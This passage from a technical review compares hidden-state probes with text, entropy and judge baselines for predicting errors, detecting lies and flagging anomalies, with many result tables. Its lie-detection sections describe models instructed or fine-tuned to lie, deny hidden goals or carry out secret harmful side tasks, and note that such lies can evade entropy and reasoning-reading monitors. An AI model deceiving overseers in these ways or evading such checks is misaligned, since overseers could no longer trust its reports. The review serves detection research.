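| Hard mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 20,590 | Eleven text features | 0.773 | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) |
| GSM8K, text before the final answer | 273 | Length and token confidence | 0.731 | 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) |
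| Logic, first 48 tokens | 45 | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Harder logic, first 48 tokens | 59 | Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| GSM8K, first 96 tokens | 85 | Token confidence and question facts | 0.620 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
| Physics, Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | Nine simple measures | 0.705 | 0.067 (−0.001 to 0.137) |

### Hard mathematics problems

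Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 responses from each model to about 36,000 problems. Their main probe, a small transformer, uses hidden states from two layers at each reasoning step to predict whether the final answer is correct. On problems outside its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.814 for the 4B model and 0.809 for the 8B model. The baseline used boosted decision trees on text features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and where the final answer appears.

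Before testing the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would count as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.05. The probe beat that baseline by 0.035 and 0.036, so it failed the test. It would have passed against a weaker baseline, logistic regression on the same eleven features, which scored 0.755 and 0.738, more than 0.05 below the probe in both cases.

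The margin applied to the probe's lead, not to the gain from adding the probe to the text features. Those gains, 0.037 and 0.041, would pass a margin of 0.02 but not one of 0.05. The combined scores, about 0.815 and 0.813, are barely above the probe's own, so the probe seems to capture nearly all the predictive information in the text features and a little more. However, the baseline lacks token probabilities, a measure of problem difficulty and a language model's judgment of the text, any of which might have reduced the gain.

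The researchers also tested whether probes could find the step where a response went wrong. They restarted the model from various points in each wrong response, usually 8 or 16 times per point. They defined the failing step as the one after which no later point led to a correct answer more than 10% of the time. These steps tend to come late, so a simple rule can guess that the failure is a fixed fraction of the way through the response. On 2,289 responses from the 4B model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. The figure for a probe trained for this task was 46.3% or 45.2%, depending on how the researchers weighted its training, and the probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, the only probe they tried also did worse than the rule.

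But the probe and the rule often succeeded on different responses, with exactly one of them right in about a third of cases. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (0.2 to 5.0) with one weighting and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) with the other. The probes may therefore capture some information about the failing step that length doesn't, but the study didn't combine them with the rule. Because of an indexing error, the probes used hidden states from up to 512 tokens too early, which may have lowered all their scores.

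One classifier did reach the 0.05 margin. Given a wrong response from the 8B model, it predicted whether the model had been unable to solve the problem from the start or had gone wrong partway through. It scored 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines. This classifier used a sparse encoding of the model's internal activity, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. The same method applied to ordinary hidden states scored 0.646, below the best baseline.

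### Early signs of an error

Kirin's results come from a single-author study of small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters in the main experiments. The gain on GSM8K is hard to trust because the labels were faulty. Kirin cut off some responses at the point where the correct number first appeared, so the amount of text the probe received depended on the label. A limit of 224 tokens also stopped many responses before they reached an answer, so the labels partly reflected the limit. On 600 other problems, 60.6% of responses counted as correct with that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading script could read were correct.

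Kirin's first logic tests had a related problem. The probe used the text before the final-answer line. In 56% of answers to one set of questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in that text, so a probe could score well by checking the conclusion instead of predicting it.

To test whether the probe could predict errors before the model gave an answer, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses that had already stated one. The probe scored 0.758, while token confidence was close to chance at 0.515. But prompt length and the number of proof steps together scored 0.686 without any information from the response. Much of the probe's apparent ability to predict errors could therefore come from detecting how hard the question is.

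The combined model in this test also gave the baseline almost no weight, because Kirin had compressed the few baseline features together with 24,576 hidden-state values. The gain of 0.243 is therefore just the probe's lead over token confidence. In later tests, Kirin compressed the hidden states alone and added the baseline features afterwards.

Kirin then wrote down the analysis plan before repeating the test on 1,164 harder questions. The baseline, which included facts about the question, scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states at 0.683. Together they scored 0.734. This gain of 0.053 over the baseline is narrowly unresolved. The result depended slightly on how the software broke ties when dividing questions into groups for cross-validation, and the interval for the gain excluded zero in 16 of 31 random ways of breaking them.

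### Comparing answers to the same question

On the harder logic questions, Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using 73 pairs from the test data. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs (64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and question facts, so the probe detects more than question difficulty.

The probe doesn't seem to use any information beyond what is in the text. A word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Over all 237 pairs in the dataset, the classifier scored 76% and the probe 71%. Both may be detecting signs that the model is about to answer too soon. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the right one. The probe was correct on 76% of those pairs but 52% of the others.

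The within-question result also hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K (45% to 61%) and in 57% on a closely related model (46% to 67%), neither of which is clearly better than guessing.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, made the same kind of comparison for code. They studied diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in and revising partly hidden text. For one of these, DiffuCoder-7B, a probe ranked working programs above failing ones for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842. Token entropy scored 0.838 and another confidence measure scored 0.798. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703.

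These comparisons probably favour the probe, because the researchers reported results from its best layer without using separate data to choose that layer. The DiffuCoder result is also based on only 19 problems and has no valid confidence interval. The probe seems to respond to more than coding style, since it scored 0.670 on programs that differed only by small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=". But the study didn't combine the probe with token entropy.

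### Physics problems and tool calls

Mishra and colleagues wrote 155 groups of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one group, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail is the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, in every version, but its probability for that answer fell by nearly two-thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. The label marks groups where this probability drops by at least 39%, so it measures sensitivity to irrelevant details, not whether the answer is wrong.

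On 135 groups, a probe scored 0.760 and a classifier based on token entropy scored 0.727. The difference of 0.033 has an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe also had an advantage because its layer was the best of 28.

Adding hidden states to the nine simple measures raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the baseline had probably overfitted, since it included entropy and still scored below entropy alone. The combined model beat the entropy classifier by only 0.045. A probe trained to predict correct answers did about as well at this task (0.766), which suggests that sensitive problems are often just hard ones.

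*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared probes with token entropy at detecting incorrect tool calls by AI agents. The agents used software tools to complete simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The researchers trained the probes only on normal runs, then tested them on normal runs and on three kinds of attack. Token entropy scored higher than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, an attack on Qwen2.5-14B in which the probe's score fell to 0.431 and entropy scored 0.758.

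The probe was at a disadvantage because it used a single hidden state from just before the tool call, while entropy was measured over every token of the call. It also had few training examples, about 1,000 across the three models. A probe that used hidden states from the call itself might have done better. The study didn't fit models that combined the probe with entropy, so it doesn't show whether the probe adds anything to entropy.

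### Deciding when not to answer

Kirin tested whether the probe helps decide which answers to withhold by keeping only the 70% of logic answers with the best scores. Accuracy on these was 92.6% when the scores used the probe and 88.4% when they used only simple features such as length and token confidence. This probe used the reasoning up to the final-answer line.

The early probe added nothing measurable once several finished answers could be compared. Kirin's baseline used each answer's length, log-probability and token entropy, facts about the question, and the number of other samples that agreed. Adding the probe changed the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible cutoffs, by −0.0004 (−0.0014 to 0.0005) on logic questions and 0.0004 (−0.0003 to 0.0010) on GSM8K. The probe still had some ability to find errors that every sample shared, with an AUROC of 0.69 on logic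 answers where all the samples agreed, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, too few to affect the overall result.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, make a stronger case for combining the two kinds of signal. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of trivia questions and two sets of medical or biomedical questions. Their probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. Adding it to the answer's average log-probability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.088 on average.

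Adding the probe to semantic entropy, which was usually the better baseline, raised AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases and lowered it by 0.005 on average. For Ministral-8B on one of the medical sets, semantic entropy scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the two together 0.628. A well-fitted model combining the two would have given the probe very little weight here.

This probably happened because the researchers fitted the combined model on the questions they had used to train the probe, instead of using out-of-sample scores. The Ministral result suggests that the resulting bias was not mild, although they call it that. The study may therefore underestimate how much the probe adds to semantic entropy.

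The gain was clearest for Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. Many of the model's wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe often assigned these a higher risk. This is consistent with probes being most useful for confident errors.

Adding the probe can also bring error rates closer to their targets. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues set cutoffs meant to hold Ministral-8B's error rate among accepted answers to targets between 5% and 30%. With log-probability alone, the actual rate missed its target by 18.7 percentage points on average, and adding the probe reduced this to 7.0. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average miss only from 7.1 to 6.1, on about 150 test questions. This probe used only the question, so a baseline that used facts about the question might have provided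 some of the same benefit.

### Long answers

Probes beat the baselines by the most on long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled about 25,000 training responses. The researchers scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models.

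| Test | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| Long factual answers | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| Long medical answers | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| Trivia | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| Trivia | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
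| Mathematics | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

On long answers, the probe beat token entropy by between 0.11 and 0.23. The study didn't fit a combined model, but with leads this large, combining the probe with entropy would almost certainly do much better than raw entropy alone. The medical questions were not in the training data, so the probe hadn't just learned the quirks of one dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe caught 59% to 65% of the made-up details in long factual answers, compared with 29% to 30% for entropy.

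The study did not compare the probes with a trained baseline, such as a text classifier trained on the same 25,000 responses, and the entropy scores used no labels. The labels are also imperfect. A person agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and the labelling method caught about 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted in accurate text.

Another experiment suggests that a text classifier might do well. The researchers trained stronger probes, which also slightly adjust the model's weights, on five models. They then used each probe and its model to check text written by the other four. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. The model checking the text has no access to the writer's hidden states, so most of the signal must be recoverable from the text. A linear probe may still require the least computation, because it adds almost none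 to a model that is already running.

### Why some probes add more than others

How much hidden states add depends largely on the strength of the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline that combined several signals from the output. On one set of tasks, the baseline already did well and the hidden states added little. They added more on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives a text baseline little information. Removing signals from the baseline could increase the gain from hidden states while making the combined model worse. A large gain can therefore reflect a poor baseline, so interpreting it requires the combined model's score.

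Controlling for difficulty also reduces the gains. In the three studies that measured how much probes add to a baseline, most of the gains with intervals above zero were over baselines that didn't directly measure difficulty. Kirin's set of 680 logic questions, described earlier, is an exception.

Probes on hidden states may be better at predicting what a model will do than whether it is right. Kazei's probe for correct answers barely beat the best baseline on Qwen3-1.7B, but a probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat a word-count classifier by 7.4 points, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended. Kazei argues that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must encode the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts that may not be in the model.

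Probes can help more with long answers. As in the biography tests, token entropy can be high at a correct name, sometimes only because the model could have mentioned many other true things there. A probe can learn to ignore this kind of uncertainty.

Similar gains are significant in some tests and not in others because the sample sizes differ. The interval for Kirin's harder logic questions implies a standard error of about 0.03, so the true gain would have needed to be about 0.08 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, or about 0.10 for the physics problems. By the same calculation, Kirin would have needed about 250 wrong answers, rather than 59, to reliably detect a gain of 0.04. Subhnil and colleagues found roughly that gain with more than 20,000 wrong answers, and it lies inside the interval of every unresolved result in the table of increments.

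## Testing lie and honesty probes

Token entropy is a natural baseline for an error probe because models are often uncertain when they are wrong. But a model that lies may be certain of what it will say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instructed three models to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly. The false answer got more than 99% of the probability that the models divided between the two options. The entropy over those options is then below 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split, so token entropy would make these lies look like confident, correct answers.

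The main baselines for a lie probe are therefore the visible text and a language model that reads it. How well they work depends on the type of lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a falsehood contextual if it contradicts something already established in the transcript, as when an agent reports that a test passed but its log shows a failure. It calls other lies introspective. For example, if a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts the denial. To spot the lie, a reader would have to know how the model was trained.

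### How surface cues get into a lie probe

Many lie probes are trained on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, then inserts a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's reply. The researcher repeats this with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive and the same statement, then trains a logistic regression to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model received. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the regression can't use whether the statement turned out to be true.

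The reply is the same in both cases, so its wording can't help the probe. But the instructions differ, and a probe could do well in training just by detecting the word "deceptive" earlier in the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the layer, the statements and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the result is also consistent with each probe learning the particular role its instructions describe. On one set of lies told under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374, while a probe whose instructions mentioned dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

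Another design uses a follow-up question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it, and asked them which country a city is in. They then asked each model whether it had lied, and trained a probe on the hidden state at its yes-or-no answer. They discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed, so "yes" appears in the training data only after a lie. The probe can use the word "yes" to identify those lies, and the instruction to lie may help it identify the lies that the model denies.

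Hollinsworth and colleagues designed most of their training data to block these shortcuts. They took honest and dishonest replies, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and made two versions of each conversation, one ending in yes and the other in no. Whether the final answer is a lie then depends on both the first reply and the final answer, so neither predicts the label alone. When they use the probe, they score the conversation with "Yes" inserted and again with "No", then take the difference. This cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

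A probe can also learn the wrong thing when the truth and the expected answer coincide in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit is always the expected answer. A probe fitted only on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model spoke to rivals, meaning its scores were almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, so the comparison between the two isn't clean. Still, the results show that a model may still represent the truth when a probe scores below chance.

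### Eight earlier probes and role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested how much such cues affect published probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a character's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant says by default. Not everyone would call that lying, but users see the same false statement whether or not it counts as a lie.

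In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. In the second, the researchers place both answers after the character prompt, which removes this clue. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B and some of the probes.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
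| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair and follow-up probes fell below chance once the prompts were the same. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changed, which suggests that the other two relied partly on the prompt.

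The compliance test uses questions for which the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, it replies either "(13)" or "[11]". All the earlier probes shown here mostly ranked the false replies as more honest than the true ones, so they seem to respond to whether the model is following instructions. The new probe's training data include questions where the model must disobey to tell the truth, so its perfect score on this test isn't surprising. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is more informative. But the questions are simple enough for a capable language model to check the answers from the text, and the experiment doesn't measure what any probe would add to such a check.

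### What probes add when the text reveals the lie

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* comes closest to applying nested models to lie probes. It starts with the query and the reply, adds a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then adds hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the one nearest the output. At each step it keeps the existing classifier and trains a new part on top. The data are 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts from each of four models. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then judged whether statements were true.

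Full access raised AUROC to about 0.99 on both Mistral and Gemma. That was a gain over text alone of 0.21 on Mistral, where text alone did worst, and 0.08 on Gemma, where it did best. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average across the four models, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. On Llama and Qwen, nearly all of the gain from access came with the first hidden layer, so the log-probabilities can't have added much there, as we would expect if models lie confidently.

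The gain of 0.13 probably overstates what hidden states add to a good text baseline. The study's text classifier uses compressed word counts, but a language model could catch most of the lies by reading the replies, because every lie in this dataset is a false answer to a simple factual question that such a model could answer correctly. The text classifier also wasn't given the instruction to lie, whereas that instruction was in the model's input, so the hidden states may reflect it. The paper suggests that the probe may have learned partly to detect the instruction.

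The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With 3,000 transcripts and every layer, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the original kind and 0.67 on the new ones. On Llama, the probe scored about 0.80 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood about itself. The prompt may also tell the model to lie in that setting. The probe scored 0.49 when the model gave wrong answers to questions from someone with harmful aims. On these wrong answers, log-probabilities gave the best results, and adding hidden states made detection slightly worse. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect may therefore gain much less than 0.13.

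Avi Parrack and colleagues proposed a more demanding baseline in 2025. Their "black-to-white performance boost" is how much a text-only monitor improves when it also receives a probe's output. This is close to measuring what a probe adds to a language-model judge. They found the boosts weak but encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues note that Parrack's team also found probes that often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

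*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also combined probes with text monitors, though it looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, not for lies. The researchers ran a language-model monitor on cases where the probe's score was closest to the middle of the range, then averaged the two scores. The combined score often did better than either method alone, even when the monitor was a 1-billion-parameter model weaker than the probe. It did not improve on the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

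GPT-4o had labelled these conversations by reading them, so the text contained everything needed to predict the label. The probe could help a weak monitor only by making up for that monitor's mistakes or by averaging out noise, which explains why the benefit disappeared with a better monitor. An equal-weight average is also a crude way to combine scores, and a fitted combination might have produced a small gain even with the better monitor. The probe's clearest advantage was that it needed about a million times less computation than monitors of similar accuracy.

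Word counts did nearly as well as probes at detecting sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong or who pushes an opinion. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a model gave in after a user rejected its earlier answer. They matched the average conversation length in the two classes. The table gives AUROCs.

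| Model and topic | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues found that the probe beat a word-count baseline by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. Many of the answers can be guessed from phrases such as "You're right to push back." The researchers conclude that Llama's hidden states contain some information that the text doesn't. But the word counts covered only the model's responses, while the hidden states came from the end of the whole conversation. Word counts also ignore word order, so a language model reading the same conversation might do as well as the probe. Each test set had only about 100 examples, so the smaller leads are hard to distinguish from noise.

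Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with much stronger monitors. They gave AI agents ordinary computing tasks and secretly instructed some to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything wrong, inserted an answer, and scored that answer with the probe. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the other set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

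These leads are small in absolute terms, but in the first, the probe makes over 40% fewer ranking errors than the monitor. The probe and the monitor were also scored separately, so combining them could help more. The comparison may favour the probe, because the monitor didn't see the agent's instructions or reasoning, and the hidden states may reflect both. Detecting the secret instruction wouldn't be enough to separate harmful steps from harmless ones, though, because the harmless steps in the test include those that an agent took before starting the side task.

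### When lies and honest replies use the same words

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes lies in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does. Probes trained on other data do very badly on these lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, five kinds of probe on Mistral had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, while a probe trained on part of the same dataset reached about 0.94.

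The wording of the replies could explain much of the second figure, so it doesn't prove that hidden states reveal the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, while most honest replies were not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. One of the paper's own detectors, which compares hidden states from different role-play characters, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

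To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A detector that uses only the reply's text must give them all the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

They then tested a "knowledge direction" in the model's hidden states, which they had built without using any lies. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. The direction was the average hidden state of the first group minus that of the second. On Llama's identical replies, it scored 0.793 (0.728 to 0.852). An ordinary instruction-pair probe scored 0.779, which isn't significantly different, so this construction may not have been necessary.

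The question could still explain these scores, even though the reply can't. The model lied about some questions and was honest about others, and the hidden states depend on the question as well as the reply. If the model was better at biology than at computer security, for instance, a detector would do better than chance just by recognising biology questions.

The researchers scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions, which shows how large such differences may be. The middle 95% of AUROCs went up to 0.733. With this many lies and honest replies, a score unrelated to the label would rarely exceed 0.58. The hidden states of lies and honest replies must therefore differ along many directions, perhaps because of the questions' topics. The next table compares the knowledge direction with the top of this random range on all four models.

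| Model | Lies with matching wording | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 494 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not listed | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same, and there are too few lies to draw a conclusion. On Llama and Mistral, the knowledge direction clearly beats random directions, but the comparison lacks a baseline classifier that reads the questions, so we don't know whether the direction would beat one.

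As another control for models fine-tuned to lie, Al Zami and colleagues also fed each transcript to the original model. If its hidden states also separate the lies from the honest replies, the difference must be in the text. In one test, a version of Llama knew the user's gender but denied it. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original, so most of the signal seems to have come from the fine-tuning. But random directions reached 0.824 in the fine-tuned model, and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440.

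Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the question and reply fixed and changed the model instead. They took two fine-tuned models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

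This is much stronger evidence than the identical replies alone, because no reader of the transcript could do better than chance. But the two models had different training, so the probe may be detecting that the model with the goal is more familiar with the goal's subject. In a related test, the probe distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from those about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. That makes a general difference between the models a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out familiarity. A model trained on the same subject without acquiring the goal would be a useful control.

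### Judges that read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the reasoning can expose a lie that isn't evident from the reply alone. Cooney and colleagues compared probes with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the reasoning and the reply but not the system prompt. They first tested on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The judge, two probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions all tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

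They then fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something, such as a habit of inventing citations. The next table shows the results for the detectors other than the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
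|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers point out that the test favoured the judge because they kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. For example, one model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. The lie was easy to detect from that reasoning, but a judge that saw only the denial would have had no evidence of it.

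The probes also look worse on balanced accuracy than on AUROC, because the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers and these transferred poorly to the fine-tuned models. The two probes rank the trained lies equally well, so the gap between their balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65 comes mostly from the thresholds. An AUROC of 0.75 is too low to justify confident claims about what a model believes. A probe with that score might still add something to the judge, but Cooney and colleagues didn't combine them.

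Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported that their probes work well in this setting. They trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts, and their largest probe combines many layers and tokens. The earlier failure therefore seems due more to those particular probes than to a lack of information in the hidden states. They also argue that visible reasoning is fragile evidence, because training can shape what models write there and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. A probe that adds nothing to a judge today could become useful if the reasoning stops being informative.

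### Are probes only re-reading the text?

The argument that probes add nothing beyond text baselines starts from Gao's point that a fixed model's hidden states depend entirely on the text it has processed. This argument seems largely right for contextual lies. Probes improve least on the text baseline where that baseline is strong, and if a judge reads the text well enough, the probe's only advantages should eventually be speed and low cost.

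The argument is weaker than it seems for introspective lies, because the same transcript can be a lie from one model and honest from another. A judge that reads a single transcript doesn't have the information to distinguish these cases, although a classifier fitted to one model could in principle learn which questions that model can answer or which goal it is hiding. The hidden states depend on the model's weights as well as the text, so they can supply the missing information. The tests with matched replies support this, but they cover few models, and most of the strongest results come from models that researchers had trained to lie.

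A probe can be useful here without detecting lying itself. A denial of knowledge is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so a probe that detects knowledge could be combined with a text classifier that detects denials. Both signals are needed, because the model may know the answer and give it, or may truthfully deny knowing it. As in the exclusive-or example, the regression would need a term for the product of the two signals.

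Researchers could test this fairly by taking two versions of a model, teaching each the answers to a different half of a set of questions, and having both deny knowing any of the answers. Each question would then appear once with a lie and once with an honest denial, in identical words, and both versions would lie equally often. A classifier that saw only the text would score 0.5, as would one that only recognised which version was speaking. The baseline should also include the model's own answer when asked whether it lied, measured by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", since this takes only one more question and already reflects the model's weights.

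## Testing anomaly detectors

A lie probe may miss kinds of lie that its training data don't include. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples, so it can in principle catch new kinds of failure, but it can't distinguish the departures from normal that matter from those that don't. It may give a prompt in an unfamiliar format the same anomaly score as a prompt that triggers hidden malicious behaviour. Simple baselines are therefore especially important, because an anomaly detector can succeed just by flagging text that is unusually long or oddly worded.

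### Distance from normal hidden states

Many anomaly detectors use the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a hidden state x is from the average normal one, μ, relative to how the normal ones vary:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies across normal examples and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Among normal examples, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.6x₁x₂)/0.36. The point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, and (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but (2, −2) scores higher because it breaks the normal pattern of the two numbers rising and falling together.

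*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that ranking examples by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the normal data.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which makes the distance easy to overfit. With 4,096 numbers and 5,000 normal examples, the average squared distance is about 4,100 for the examples used to fit Σ and about 22,700 for new normal examples from the same bell-shaped distribution. The test therefore needs new normal examples, because comparing anomalies with the ones used to fit Σ would give a nearly perfect AUROC even if the detector were useless.

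### A nested test without training anomalies

Four baselines are easy to compute without examples of anomalies. Three measure how far the input's perplexity, length, or text embedding is from the average for normal inputs. The fourth is the highest probability the model gives to any output.

The researcher first fits the detector on normal data, chooses its layer without using any anomalies, and freezes it. They then collect a labelled set of anomalies and fresh normal cases and run the usual nested comparison, fitting the two small regressions on one part of the set and comparing them on the rest. Because the detector is frozen, the anomalies affect only the few weights that combine its score with the baselines.

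The result applies only to the kinds of anomaly tested. A detector might add 0.10 to the baselines on prompts with one kind of hidden trigger and nothing on prompts with another. If the researcher has several kinds of anomaly, it helps to fit the regressions on some and test them on a kind that was left out, because in real use the next anomaly may be unlike any of the earlier ones.

### Does the distribution of entropies add to its mean?

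*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* treats a hallucination as a departure from normal token entropies. It defines F₀(z) as the share of tokens in non-hallucinated answers whose entropy is at most z. A standard way to test a new answer against this curve is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between F₀ and the same curve for the new answer. The paper argues that this test can do badly on short answers and proposes the Calibrated Entropy Score instead:

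CES = √[F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy)].

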